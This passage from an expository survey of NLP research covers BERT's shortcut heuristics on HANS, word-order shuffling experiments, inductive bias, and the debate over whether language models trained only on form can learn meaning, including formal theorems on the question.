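Guessing would score 50% in both columns. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT was wrong every time. It did best on clauses after words like "if" and "unless", where it was right about half the time.

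HANS is also hard for people. Three linguists scored 97%, but paid online workers scored 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so they were not applying the rules that BERT seemed to apply.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the premise is negated, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can get those right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation.

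### Scrambled sentences

If BERT mostly matches words, the order of the words should hardly matter. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested this on six tasks from the GLUE collection with fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was 100% before the change by construction, and a model that needed word order should have fallen to 50%. Their measure of sensitivity is therefore

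sensitivity = (100 − accuracy after shuffling) / 50

| Task | Accuracy after shuffling (%) | Sensitivity | Accuracy after swapping two nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable English? | 50.7 | 0.99 | 71.8 |
| Does one text follow from another? | 75.7 | 0.49 | 85.9 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2 | 0.34 | 86.9 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 0.32 | 96.5 |
| Is the film review positive? | 84.0 | 0.32 | 97.8 |
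| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 0.21 | 94.3 |

Scrambling the words changed the models' answers when the task was to judge grammar, but mostly did not on other tasks. Pham and colleagues thought that a system with real understanding should reject scrambled input or do no better than chance on it. This standard is too strict for film reviews, because people can also tell that "the film thrilling performances are 's" is praise. The models' errors with swapped nouns are harder to excuse. One swap turned a question about how smoking marijuana can give you lung cancer into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", and such changes rarely stopped a model from classifying two questions as duplicates.

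These models had seen normal word order in pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed it there too. They pretrained RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned them on ordinary sentences. On average, accuracy on GLUE tasks and the PAWS paraphrase test was only 3.3 points lower than after normal pretraining. When the pretraining text consisted of words drawn at random from the whole corpus, accuracy was 18 points lower. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mostly because the model learns which words occur together, not because it discovers grammar.

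Other results from Sinha and colleagues support a narrower conclusion. When they tested subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences without fine-tuning, the shuffled model scored 59%, compared with 91% for the model pretrained on normal word order. Shuffled pretraining had therefore left the model without a good deal of grammar, which it either didn't need for the fine-tuned tasks or could learn during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well, accuracy barely changed on two tasks but dropped noticeably on the others.

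Their parsing probes showed the loss much less clearly. A multilayer probe found the right head for 87% of words in the Penn Treebank with the normal model and 79% with the shuffled one. It reached 80% with the model pretrained on randomly drawn words, which had no real sentences to learn syntax from.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models had kept some information about order. They fed ordinary sentences to Sinha and colleagues' models and trained a linear classifier to tell which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time on the normal model, 72% on the shuffled one and 50% on a model without position vectors.

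Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the software cut them into pieces, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance when shuffled. Even shuffling the pieces themselves left some information about word order, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

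Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tasks. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", working out who "he" is requires knowing who explained the theory to whom, which English expresses by word order. The table combines their results with Sinha and colleagues':

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled sentences | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
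| Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| Pronouns like the one about Sid (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Filling gaps in news summaries (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

The last two tasks are among those where shuffling did the most damage, and the designers of both had filtered out examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. This suggests that the small losses on GLUE are due more to the tasks than to the models. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the shuffled models on word analogies and again found only slight differences. It lists the same possible explanations: the tasks don't need word order, the models don't rely on it, or shuffling leaves the essential order intact. It considers none of them widely validated.

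### Whether to blame the data or the model

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen attributed the poor results on HANS mainly to the training data. Goldberg had found that the smaller BERT usually picks the right verb form, which requires some ability to tell the subject from other nouns. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 0% on the HANS examples that swapped subject and object. McCoy and his colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had destroyed this ability. More probably, they thought, the training had not taught BERT that the ability mattered for inference.

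To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. It might have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT was right every time about pairs with swapped subjects and objects, even though it hadn't trained on any. But the extra data also gave it a new shortcut for passives. If the training set included only passives whose hypothesis followed, BERT accepted all the others too, and if it included only those whose hypothesis didn't follow, BERT rejected all the others.

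A second study points towards the model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but scores on the HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The data can't explain this spread, because it was the same in every run. McCoy and colleagues argued that many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well and that BERT isn't strongly biased towards any of them, so chance determines which one a run reaches. They suggested that models may need a stronger inductive bias, a tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the training data equally well.

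Later work suggests that the runs had learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and others found that the runs that did well on HANS and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. If the weights of a good run were gradually changed into those of a bad one, some of the models in between would do worse than either.

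Pretraining can change a model's inductive bias. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this with twenty tasks whose training examples fit two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. The test sentences had one feature but not the other, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The score is the correlation between these answers and those the linguistic rule would give. In this task, it ranges from 1 if the model always follows the verb to −1 if it always follows "the".

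They compared RoBERTa models pretrained on between one million and one billion words with the public version, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion. When only one rule fitted the training data, most of the models could learn it whether it was linguistic or surface, so even those with little pretraining encoded the linguistic features. When both a linguistic and a surface rule fitted, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa often chose the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time, especially when the surface feature was capitalisation.

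Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training examples with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched.

The trend across their own models is good evidence that more pretraining strengthens the linguistic preference. The evidence for the last step, from one billion words to 30 billion, is weaker because it comes from a single model that also trained on other kinds of text, such as news and web pages.

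These results narrow the dispute over whether the data or the model is to blame. Several rules fit MNLI, and BERT's inductive biases and chance determine which one it learns, so changing either the data or the biases can help. Pretraining and counterexamples also partly substitute for each other, since a model with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to stop using the surface rule.

### What follows from a failed test

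When a model fails a test like HANS, its high score on the original task is no longer good evidence of the ability the task was meant to measure. But the failure applies to that fine-tuned model, not to everything the pretrained encoder has learned. BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, but other fine-tuning runs and 30,000 extra examples gave very different results, so the score doesn't show that BERT can't tell them apart. Passing HANS is also weak evidence of the ability, because a model that avoids the three rules HANS tests for may still use others, as the experiment with passives showed.

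Understanding is not a single ability that one test could confirm or rule out. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, point out that understanding an instruction to do a backflip can mean using the phrase correctly in an essay, recognising a backflip or attempting one. A failed inference test is evidence mainly about the first of these, the use of language within text.

These experiments tested models from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't show how often the models of 2025 and 2026 rely on shortcuts. Rerunning HANS or Ettinger's sentences on newer models would not settle this, because both have long been public and may be in the models' training data. A better test would use new sentence patterns and reverse the right answer while keeping the words nearly the same, as Niven and Kao did with their negated claims.

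## The argument that form alone cannot yield meaning

A failed test such as HANS counts against a particular model, and a better model might pass it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form, the observable side of language, has no way to learn meaning, so a better model of the same kind would not overcome this limit. They cited results from Niven and Kao and from McCoy and colleagues as warnings about high scores, but their argument does not depend on those results.

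Bender and Koller also objected to how researchers described their models. Devlin and colleagues had written of training a model that "understands sentence relationships", and Petroni and colleagues had credited models with recalling factual knowledge. Bender and Koller called such phrases gross overclaims if the words were meant in their ordinary human sense, and said that researchers using them as technical terms should define them.

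The argument applies to any system trained only to predict strings, including BERT before fine-tuning, but not to a BERT fine-tuned on inference, because labels such as "entailed" give the model information about how the meanings of two sentences are related.

### Form, intent and standing meaning

Form includes marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression, such as giving someone a piece of information or getting them to open a window. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the two:

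M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) where people can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

A chef who says "We're out of food" to a waiter may want him to stop taking orders. If she says it to an assistant, she may want him to go to the store. The standing meaning, roughly that no food is left, is the same in both cases. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings. The listener works out the standing meaning from his knowledge of English, then uses the situation and what he knows about the chef to guess her intent.

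Intents always concern something outside language, though it can be non-physical, such as a bank account, a file system or an imaginary world. What a speaker says about it can also be false, since the chef may be lying so that she can go home early. Standing meanings are also tied to something outside language, because there must be a way to interpret them, such as checking whether the sentence is true.

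The argument then has four premises:

1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern something outside language.
2. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.
3. A language model's training data consists only of form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough signal to learn which intents, or which standing meanings, go with which expressions.

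It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning and does not understand. Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The first two premises are definitions. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which Bender and Koller support with thought experiments.

### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can accurately predict B's replies. He also notices which words occur in similar contexts. But he has never seen the things the words refer to, so he could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

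One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. He may well pass for B while A chats about her daily life. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't try out the instructions. B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may accept the reply, but only because she assumes that its writer meant something by it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, O would fail here because he has to connect the words to real things.

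Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 with a prompt about the bear attack. One completion was advice to place the sticks over one's head, and another was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts, and they argued that such arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM".

The claim about arithmetic turned out to be wrong within the year. Julian Michael's 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* describes how the blogger Gwern Branwen put the same kinds of question to GPT-3. The model got the arithmetic right and, after careful prompting, produced reasonable-sounding advice about bears.

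Michael thinks neither experiment is a fair test of the argument. O practises the task he later performs, imitating B, whereas GPT-2 was trained to continue web text, and a web page about someone chased by a bear need not contain good advice. GPT-3 had probably been trained on official wildlife advice, but the bear was supposed to be new to O. In an online discussion at the conference, Bender said the thought experiment was meant to show what is missing from O's input, and that whether he could fool A was not really the point. But if O's failure only illustrates the argument, it can't also be evidence that form carries too little signal, and that premise needs other support.

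### Java code and children's television

The Java case is cleaner because the meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and unlike an English sentence, the program means nearly the same thing in every context. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. The model might learn that programmers often write "return x * 2", but Bender and Koller argue that it couldn't learn from the training data that this turns 3 into 6.

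In a companion case, a model trains on English text and on photographs that are not linked to the text. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous, since the training could not have prepared any system for them. They use the tests to draw attention to what the data lacked.

They also cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned an object's name from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

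These findings support the argument less than they seem to. Television supplies pictures as well as speech, so the children who watched it lacked interaction but had far more than form to learn from. The studies also looked only at children, so they don't show what a very different learner could do with billions of words.

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The octopus thought experiment resembles the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. The room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle holds that nobody and nothing in it does. He assumes the answers are perfect and argues that behaviour is not enough for understanding, so no improvement in behaviour can count against his argument. Bender and Koller ask instead what a system can learn from its data. They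 predict that a system trained only on form will eventually behave wrongly, so a text-only system that never did would count against their argument.

Bender and Koller draw more on Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who speaks no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a dictionary that defines them in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises Harnad's answer as grounding symbols from the bottom up in sensory representations. Bender and Koller's requirement is more abstract, since a learner needs only some access to intents. For Java, a record of inputs and outputs would be enough, with no senses involved.

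### Traces of the world in text

Others had objected to Bender and Koller's Java example because the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right result. A test might state that twice(3) equals 6. They replied that a developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret such tests, and that this amounts to partial grounding.

Michael doubts that the developer has to do anything. To predict the 6, a model must work out what the program does with 3, so predicting the next token includes running programs. Code also contains weaker clues. For example, programmers almost always look up items in a list by numbers within its length, which restricts what the arithmetic leading to those numbers can be.

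This objection seems right. Bender and Koller's definition counts bytes in a file as form, and the 6 is one of those bytes. Either some form carries information about what programs do, which contradicts the fourth premise, or unit tests are more than form, in which case real training data contradicts the third. Michael cautions that programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices are systematically biased, a learner that can't run experiments may be unable to tell the bias from the rules of Java. Later theorems set limits on what a learner can recover from such assertions.

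English has no unit tests, but its words are related to one another in regular ways. Suppose that O has never seen a colour but has learned where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He then climbs onto land, and A shows him what the ends of each scale look like. He can now pick out something lavender, although nobody has shown him that colour. Michael concludes that O must have learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

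Bender accepted part of this in the conference discussion. She wrote that text is full of structure, so a learner that gets a "toe hold" somewhere can in principle combine it with that structure to learn a great deal. Koller maintained that unrestricted conversation would eventually reveal that a learner had only form. They can still say that O had learned no meaning before he came ashore, because nothing he knew was yet connected to a colour. But the practical importance of the argument then depends on how large a toehold a learner needs. Michael thinks it could be quite small, perhaps just a general built-in assumption, such as that text tends to follow the order of events.

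Bender and Koller also answer a cruder version of the objection, that enough text would be sufficient for learning meaning. Sahlgren and Carlsson imagine that O has also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read twenty years of traffic. They find it plausible that he could then say something reasonably creative about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller argue that people keep forming new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This is a good argument against a lookup table, but not against a learner that generalises. Even an old model like BERT generalises to some extent, as shown by its choice of verbs for subjects it had never seen them with.

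### Matching structures without labels

O needed A to show him the ends of the scales, but Anders Søgaard argues that a learner might manage without even that. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, he holds that reference itself is probably learnable from raw text, because the higher-order statistics of how words occur together are stable across languages and modalities. If the words for a set of things form a pattern with the same shape as the things themselves, a learner could match the two patterns to work out which word refers to which thing.

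Researchers had already done something like this between languages in 2018, when they built translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no example translations. Bender and Koller admitted that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they became as accurate as ordinary ones, but suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. A critic could fairly complain that their argument would then stand whether or not the systems became that accurate. Still, the suggestion is consistent with their definitions, since matching English words to French ones connects form only to more form.

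Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, disputes that a structure represents the world just because it matches it. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with external things so that the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Such correspondences are so easy to find that, if having one were enough for representation, almost any structure would represent countless others.

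Williams, following a common view in the philosophy of mind, adds that the system must exploit the correspondence, and that doing so must explain why it succeeds at some task. For example, rats have brain cells that are each most active when the animal is in a certain place, and cells for adjacent places tend to be active together. Several models of route planning propose that the rat uses these links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal, and that it succeeds because the pattern in its brain matches the layout of the ground.

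A language model's task is to produce text. If its vectors for cities were arranged like a map, this could be because both the vectors and the map resemble the way people write about cities, and the vectors' resemblance to the writing might alone explain the model's success. Williams thinks the models may still represent the world, but researchers would have to establish this by finding out how the models use these structures. The same distinction between encoded and used information applies to parts of speech.

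Matching is also ambiguous when a structure is symmetrical, because more than one match fits. A learner who knows only that "lukewarm" lies between "hot" and "cold" can't tell which of those two words refers to the higher temperature. A richer structure has fewer such ambiguities, but whether English has none is an empirical question.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question an assumption both sides have shared so far, that the learner has to find the connection between words and things. They argue that words can have this connection already. They draw on externalism, the view that what a speaker's words are about depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out the best-known version, the philosopher Saul Kripke's. In this version, a name gets its reference at the start of a chain of communication,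 possibly before the present speaker was born, and people pass it on.

Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but Gödel did that. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. He has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. Luke's use of the name still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would not refer to anyone.

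People can refer to things they can't recognise. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false about beeches. The philosopher Hilary Putnam held that such speakers defer to experts. O's word "coconut" may therefore still refer to coconuts even though he can't pick one out.

Applied to language models, this is an objection to the third premise. The forms in the training data have a history of referring to things, and a model doesn't need access to that history any more than Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, which they leave open. Membership may require some implicit intention to use words as the community does, and the two warn against demanding more of models than of small children.

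Their last example is Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen as his only contact with the world. He learns to exchange messages, and most people would say that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The example is fairly convincing evidence that reference does not require perception. But Izzy has a human mind, and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!", so his case is little evidence about a system that may have no intentions. The examples are also mostly names and words for kinds of things, and it is much less clear what a causal chain for "not" or "unless" would lead back to.

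*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that even a copying machine has this sort of reference. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous 999 would mostly reproduce passages from its training text, and the copies would be as meaningful as the originals. A model that draws each word independently of the others would still produce meaningful words, but a sentence made of them would have no more meaning as a whole than one the wind had happened to shape in sand.

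Bender and Koller can therefore accept the whole objection. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves note that they are asking whether a model's words are related to meanings at all, whereas the earlier question was whether a model can learn how words are related to meanings. For example, a photocopy of Luke's message refers to Peano even though the photocopier has understood nothing.

### Several kinds of understanding

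Sahlgren and Carlsson reject the second premise, which equates understanding with recovering intents. They call it an instance of the singleton fallacy because it treats understanding as one uniform thing.

Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish four kinds of understanding: structural, referential, social and performative. When someone carrying a heavy box looks at you and shouts "door!", you have structural understanding if you can use the word correctly in other sentences, referential if you can point to the door, social if you realise that the person needs help, and performative if you open it. A person can have some of these without the others. Someone who answers "yes, it is" knows what a door is but misses the request. Someone who takes the box instead of opening the door has misread the literal request but understood the need. A language model is meant to acquire only structural understanding,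 and Sahlgren and Carlsson see no theoretical reason why that should not count as real understanding.

They also think that intents are too vague to use in a formula. It is unclear whether an intent belongs to a word, a sentence or a whole novel, and speakers are not always the best judges of their own intents. Taken strictly, the definition also has the odd consequence that a scripted program that books restaurant tables by sorting each reply into a few categories of intent would understand language better than a model that does almost as well as people on reading comprehension.

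Bender and Koller can reasonably reply that the restaurant program recovers only a handful of intents that its designers listed in advance, whereas a speaker of English can recover indefinitely many, so even by their definition the program understands very little. The dispute so far is about what "understanding" means, and they could accept that there are several kinds. Their stated subject is "human-analogous" understanding, and they ask only that researchers who mean something else define it.

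Sahlgren and Carlsson also argue that if intents affect what people say, they leave traces in the text that a model can learn, and that if they left none, people could not communicate. However, listeners do not rely on words alone. Someone who says "Door!" may want it opened or may be teaching a child the word, and a listener who sees the speaker carrying a heavy box can tell which. Written text often describes the box as well, so a model can learn a good deal about such situations. Neither side has measured how much of the context writers leave out.

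### Meaning as a conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the first premise, that meaning lies in a relation to something outside language. They prefer conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. For example, *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration. Most people can say little about what these things ultimately are, but their thoughts about them still have meaning.

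A postage stamp is a more everyday example. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of scents that intelligent ants leave on their letters. Nobody learned the word by considering all these possibilities. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp is linked to that of payment.

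On this theory, telling whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, not just its training data. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text is good evidence for learning such relations because human concepts shaped it, just as measurements of the moon's movement are evidence about gravity.

Some of their examples don't count against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which never required a physical referent. The examples include "justice", which has no obvious referent, and an aphid-sized accordion, which people can think about although it doesn't exist. Both fit the definition because Bender and Koller's intents can concern abstract or purely imaginary things.

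The better reply to conceptual role theory is that a network of relations may need to be connected to something outside it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) observes that even theories which explain meaning by inference require some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". Putnam's example of Twin Earth leads to the same conclusion. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid that looks and behaves like water there has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on the two planets draw the same inferences from the word "water" but are talking about different substances, so the relations among their concepts can't explain the difference.

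Piantadosi and Hill accept much of this. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they expect models that can sense and act to have richer meanings. They deny only that a concept is meaningless without reference or these abilities, since people had a meaning for "water" before they discovered that it was H₂O.

### Stochastic parrots

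In 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave critics of language models their best-known phrase. A stochastic parrot puts words together according to their probabilities, without regard to what they mean. As Piantadosi and Hill describe the criticism, a model trained only to predict sequences has no access to the intentions of the people who wrote its training text, and intends nothing by what it produces. The octopus argument had mainly raised doubts about what a model learns, and the parrot comparison adds a claim about what it does when it generates text.

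Piantadosi and Hill reply that language models, unlike parrots, have "rich, causal, and structured internal states". They separate two senses of intent. An utterance is intentional in the semantic sense if it comes from an internal representation of its meaning, and Piantadosi and Hill think models meet this condition to the extent that they have conceptual roles. The pragmatic sense requires that the speaker be trying to achieve something. They think large models probably plan implicitly, though less well than people do.

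Experiments on BERT address only part of this. Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's choice of verb by altering what its vectors encoded about clause boundaries, so it did more than repeat familiar strings. The word "parrot" therefore doesn't fit BERT if it means a system without such internal structure. The word can also mean a system without aims, which the experiment didn't test for, and even sympathetic writers accept that description. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that a language model has no will of its own and produces output only when somebody prompts it.

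### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Van Duijn and colleagues report a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers who responded thought that training on text alone could give a model some "non-trivial" understanding of language. The survey does not measure opinion after 2022, and two researchers who expected the same behaviour from future models could have given opposite answers because they had different ideas of what "non-trivial" understanding is.

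Suppose that O knows how all the words in A's messages relate to one another. At first he can't pick out a coconut, but once A has shown him a few dozen objects, he can identify thousands more. Both sides could accept this description, but Piantadosi and Hill would say that O had known much of the meaning of "coconut" all along, while Bender and Koller would say that he had learned only a reflection of it. No experiment could decide between them, because they agree about everything O can do.

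Whether real models resemble this octopus is a question of fact. If a model needs only a few dozen examples to connect its words to the world, the claim that form alone cannot yield meaning may be true and still barely limit what engineers can build. If it needs almost as many examples as a model that has never read anything, the claim is as important as Bender and Koller thought. It is also a question of fact whether a long enough conversation would always expose a text-only model, as Koller predicted, and whether such a model has internal states that work like intentions. Chatbots that pass as people do not settle whether conversation would expose a text-only model, since their developers usually train them on human feedback as well as text. Ellie Pavlick, whose position van Duijn and colleagues also describe, holds that researchers should study the models' representations to find out whether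 they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

The two sides' views of BERT itself are closer than their slogans suggest. Piantadosi and Hill claim that language models capture some aspects of meaning and lack others. Bender and Koller wrote that BERT had probably learned something about meaning, in the way that syntax and word similarity capture something about it. They called the question of exactly what BERT had learned very interesting, and looked to BERTology for the answer.

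## Mathematical limits on learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller's octopus argument depends on the premise that form carries too little signal to learn meaning from. Michael replied that some form, such as the unit tests in code, carries a good deal. Thought experiments can't show how much signal form carries, so from 2021 researchers tried to prove theorems about it, which required narrower definitions of meaning than the informal debate had used.

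### A learner that can ask which expressions are equal

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from unit tests. When a programmer writes `assert x == 3`, readers of the code learn that two expressions have the same value at that point. Real code contains only some of these assertions, but the learner in the theorems can use an assertion oracle to check whether the values of any two expressions it chooses are equal in any context (the code around them). If the learner fails even with the oracle, the assertions in real code would not be enough either.

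The learner has to turn each expression into a representation after a finite number of queries. A second program, which can't make queries, receives two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value there. If the second program is always right, the learner has emulated the language's meaning. The representations therefore have to contain enough information to determine that `2+2` and `4` are equal, but they don't have to specify the value.

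The first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Merrill and colleagues call this strong transparency, and simple arithmetic has it. The learner can use this procedure:

```
for each string s, from shortest to longest:
    if equal(expression, s):
        return the position of s in the list
```

Given `2+2`, the procedure tries the strings in the list in order until it reaches `4`, then returns the position of `4`. It returns the same position for `1+3`. The search always ends because the list contains the expression itself. Two expressions get the same position exactly when their values are equal, and in a strongly transparent language those values are then equal in every context.

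In most programming languages, the value of a name such as `x` depends on the lines before it. For the second theorem, Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages from programs like this:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Other programs are the same except that they end with `print(True)`. In each program, n is an ordinary number such as 5. M has one fixed value throughout a language, either a whole number or infinity, and the learner isn't given that value. To tell whether `leq()` and `True` have the same value, the learner must determine whether n is less than M.

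Suppose the learner queries n = 5, n = 100 and n = 2,000, and the two expressions are equal each time. M could be infinite or 2,001. If the learner stops there, its representations are the same in both cases, so the second program gives the same answer for n = 3,000 in both, and one of those answers is wrong. However many queries the learner makes before stopping, the same problem arises at some larger n, so emulation is uncomputable for this family of languages.

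The proof relies on several assumptions:

- M can be arbitrarily large. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the range in which M might lie. If the learner knows M from the start, the problem disappears.
- The learner must finish asking questions before it sees n. One more question would settle the case of n = 3,000.
- The learner may never make a mistake, even on numbers that nobody would ever write.

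The second assumption makes the theorem less relevant to grounding than it looks. Running a program that ends with `print(leq())` gives the same information about `leq()` and `True` as the oracle does. A programmer who could run any finite number of these programs in advance, but not the one with n = 3,000, would be no better off than the learner. The learner fails because a finite number of observations can't rule out a later exception, and this limit also applies to learners with access to the world.

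Xie and Alanwar describe this work as the formal version of Bender and Koller's argument. That description fits the second theorem better than the first, which covers a case where assertions are enough. Together, the theorems support the modest claim that assertions don't always contain enough information to recover which expressions are equivalent. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version, in which "There is a number" comes before "*n* is less than it", but they prove nothing about English as a whole. If anything, they expect English to be harder than code.

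### Entailment in the text of cooperative speakers

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) argued in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that text carries information about entailment because people choose sentences for their meaning. Their ideal model has learned the exact probability of every text.

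Their simplest speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to believe that John has one, two or three cats, and the language has only three sentences: "John has at least one cat", "at least two cats" and "at least three cats". The probability that a text starts with "at least two" and continues with "at least one" is about 0.12. The probability that it starts with "at least two" and repeats it is also 0.12, because everyone who believes the second sentence believes the first. For "at least two" followed by "at least three", it is only 0.04. In general, x entails y exactly when

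p(xy) = p(xx)

Real people don't talk like this, since they try to be informative and brief. The paper therefore also defines Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied the principles of cooperative conversation. After saying x, such a speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x, w) − c(y))

Here w is what the speaker believes, I is the information that y adds for the listener, c is the cost of saying y (its length, for example), and α is the weight the speaker gives to information. If x entails y, then y adds nothing after x, just as it adds nothing after itself. This leads to the test

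p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares the probability of adding y with that of stopping. Suppose that speakers who have said "I have a cat" repeat it once for every thousand times they stop there. They should then also add it to "I have two cats" once for every thousand times they stop after that.

The theorem assumes that speakers never gain anything by repeating themselves and that the model's probabilities are exact. A later erratum added that the equation can also hold for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee entailment.

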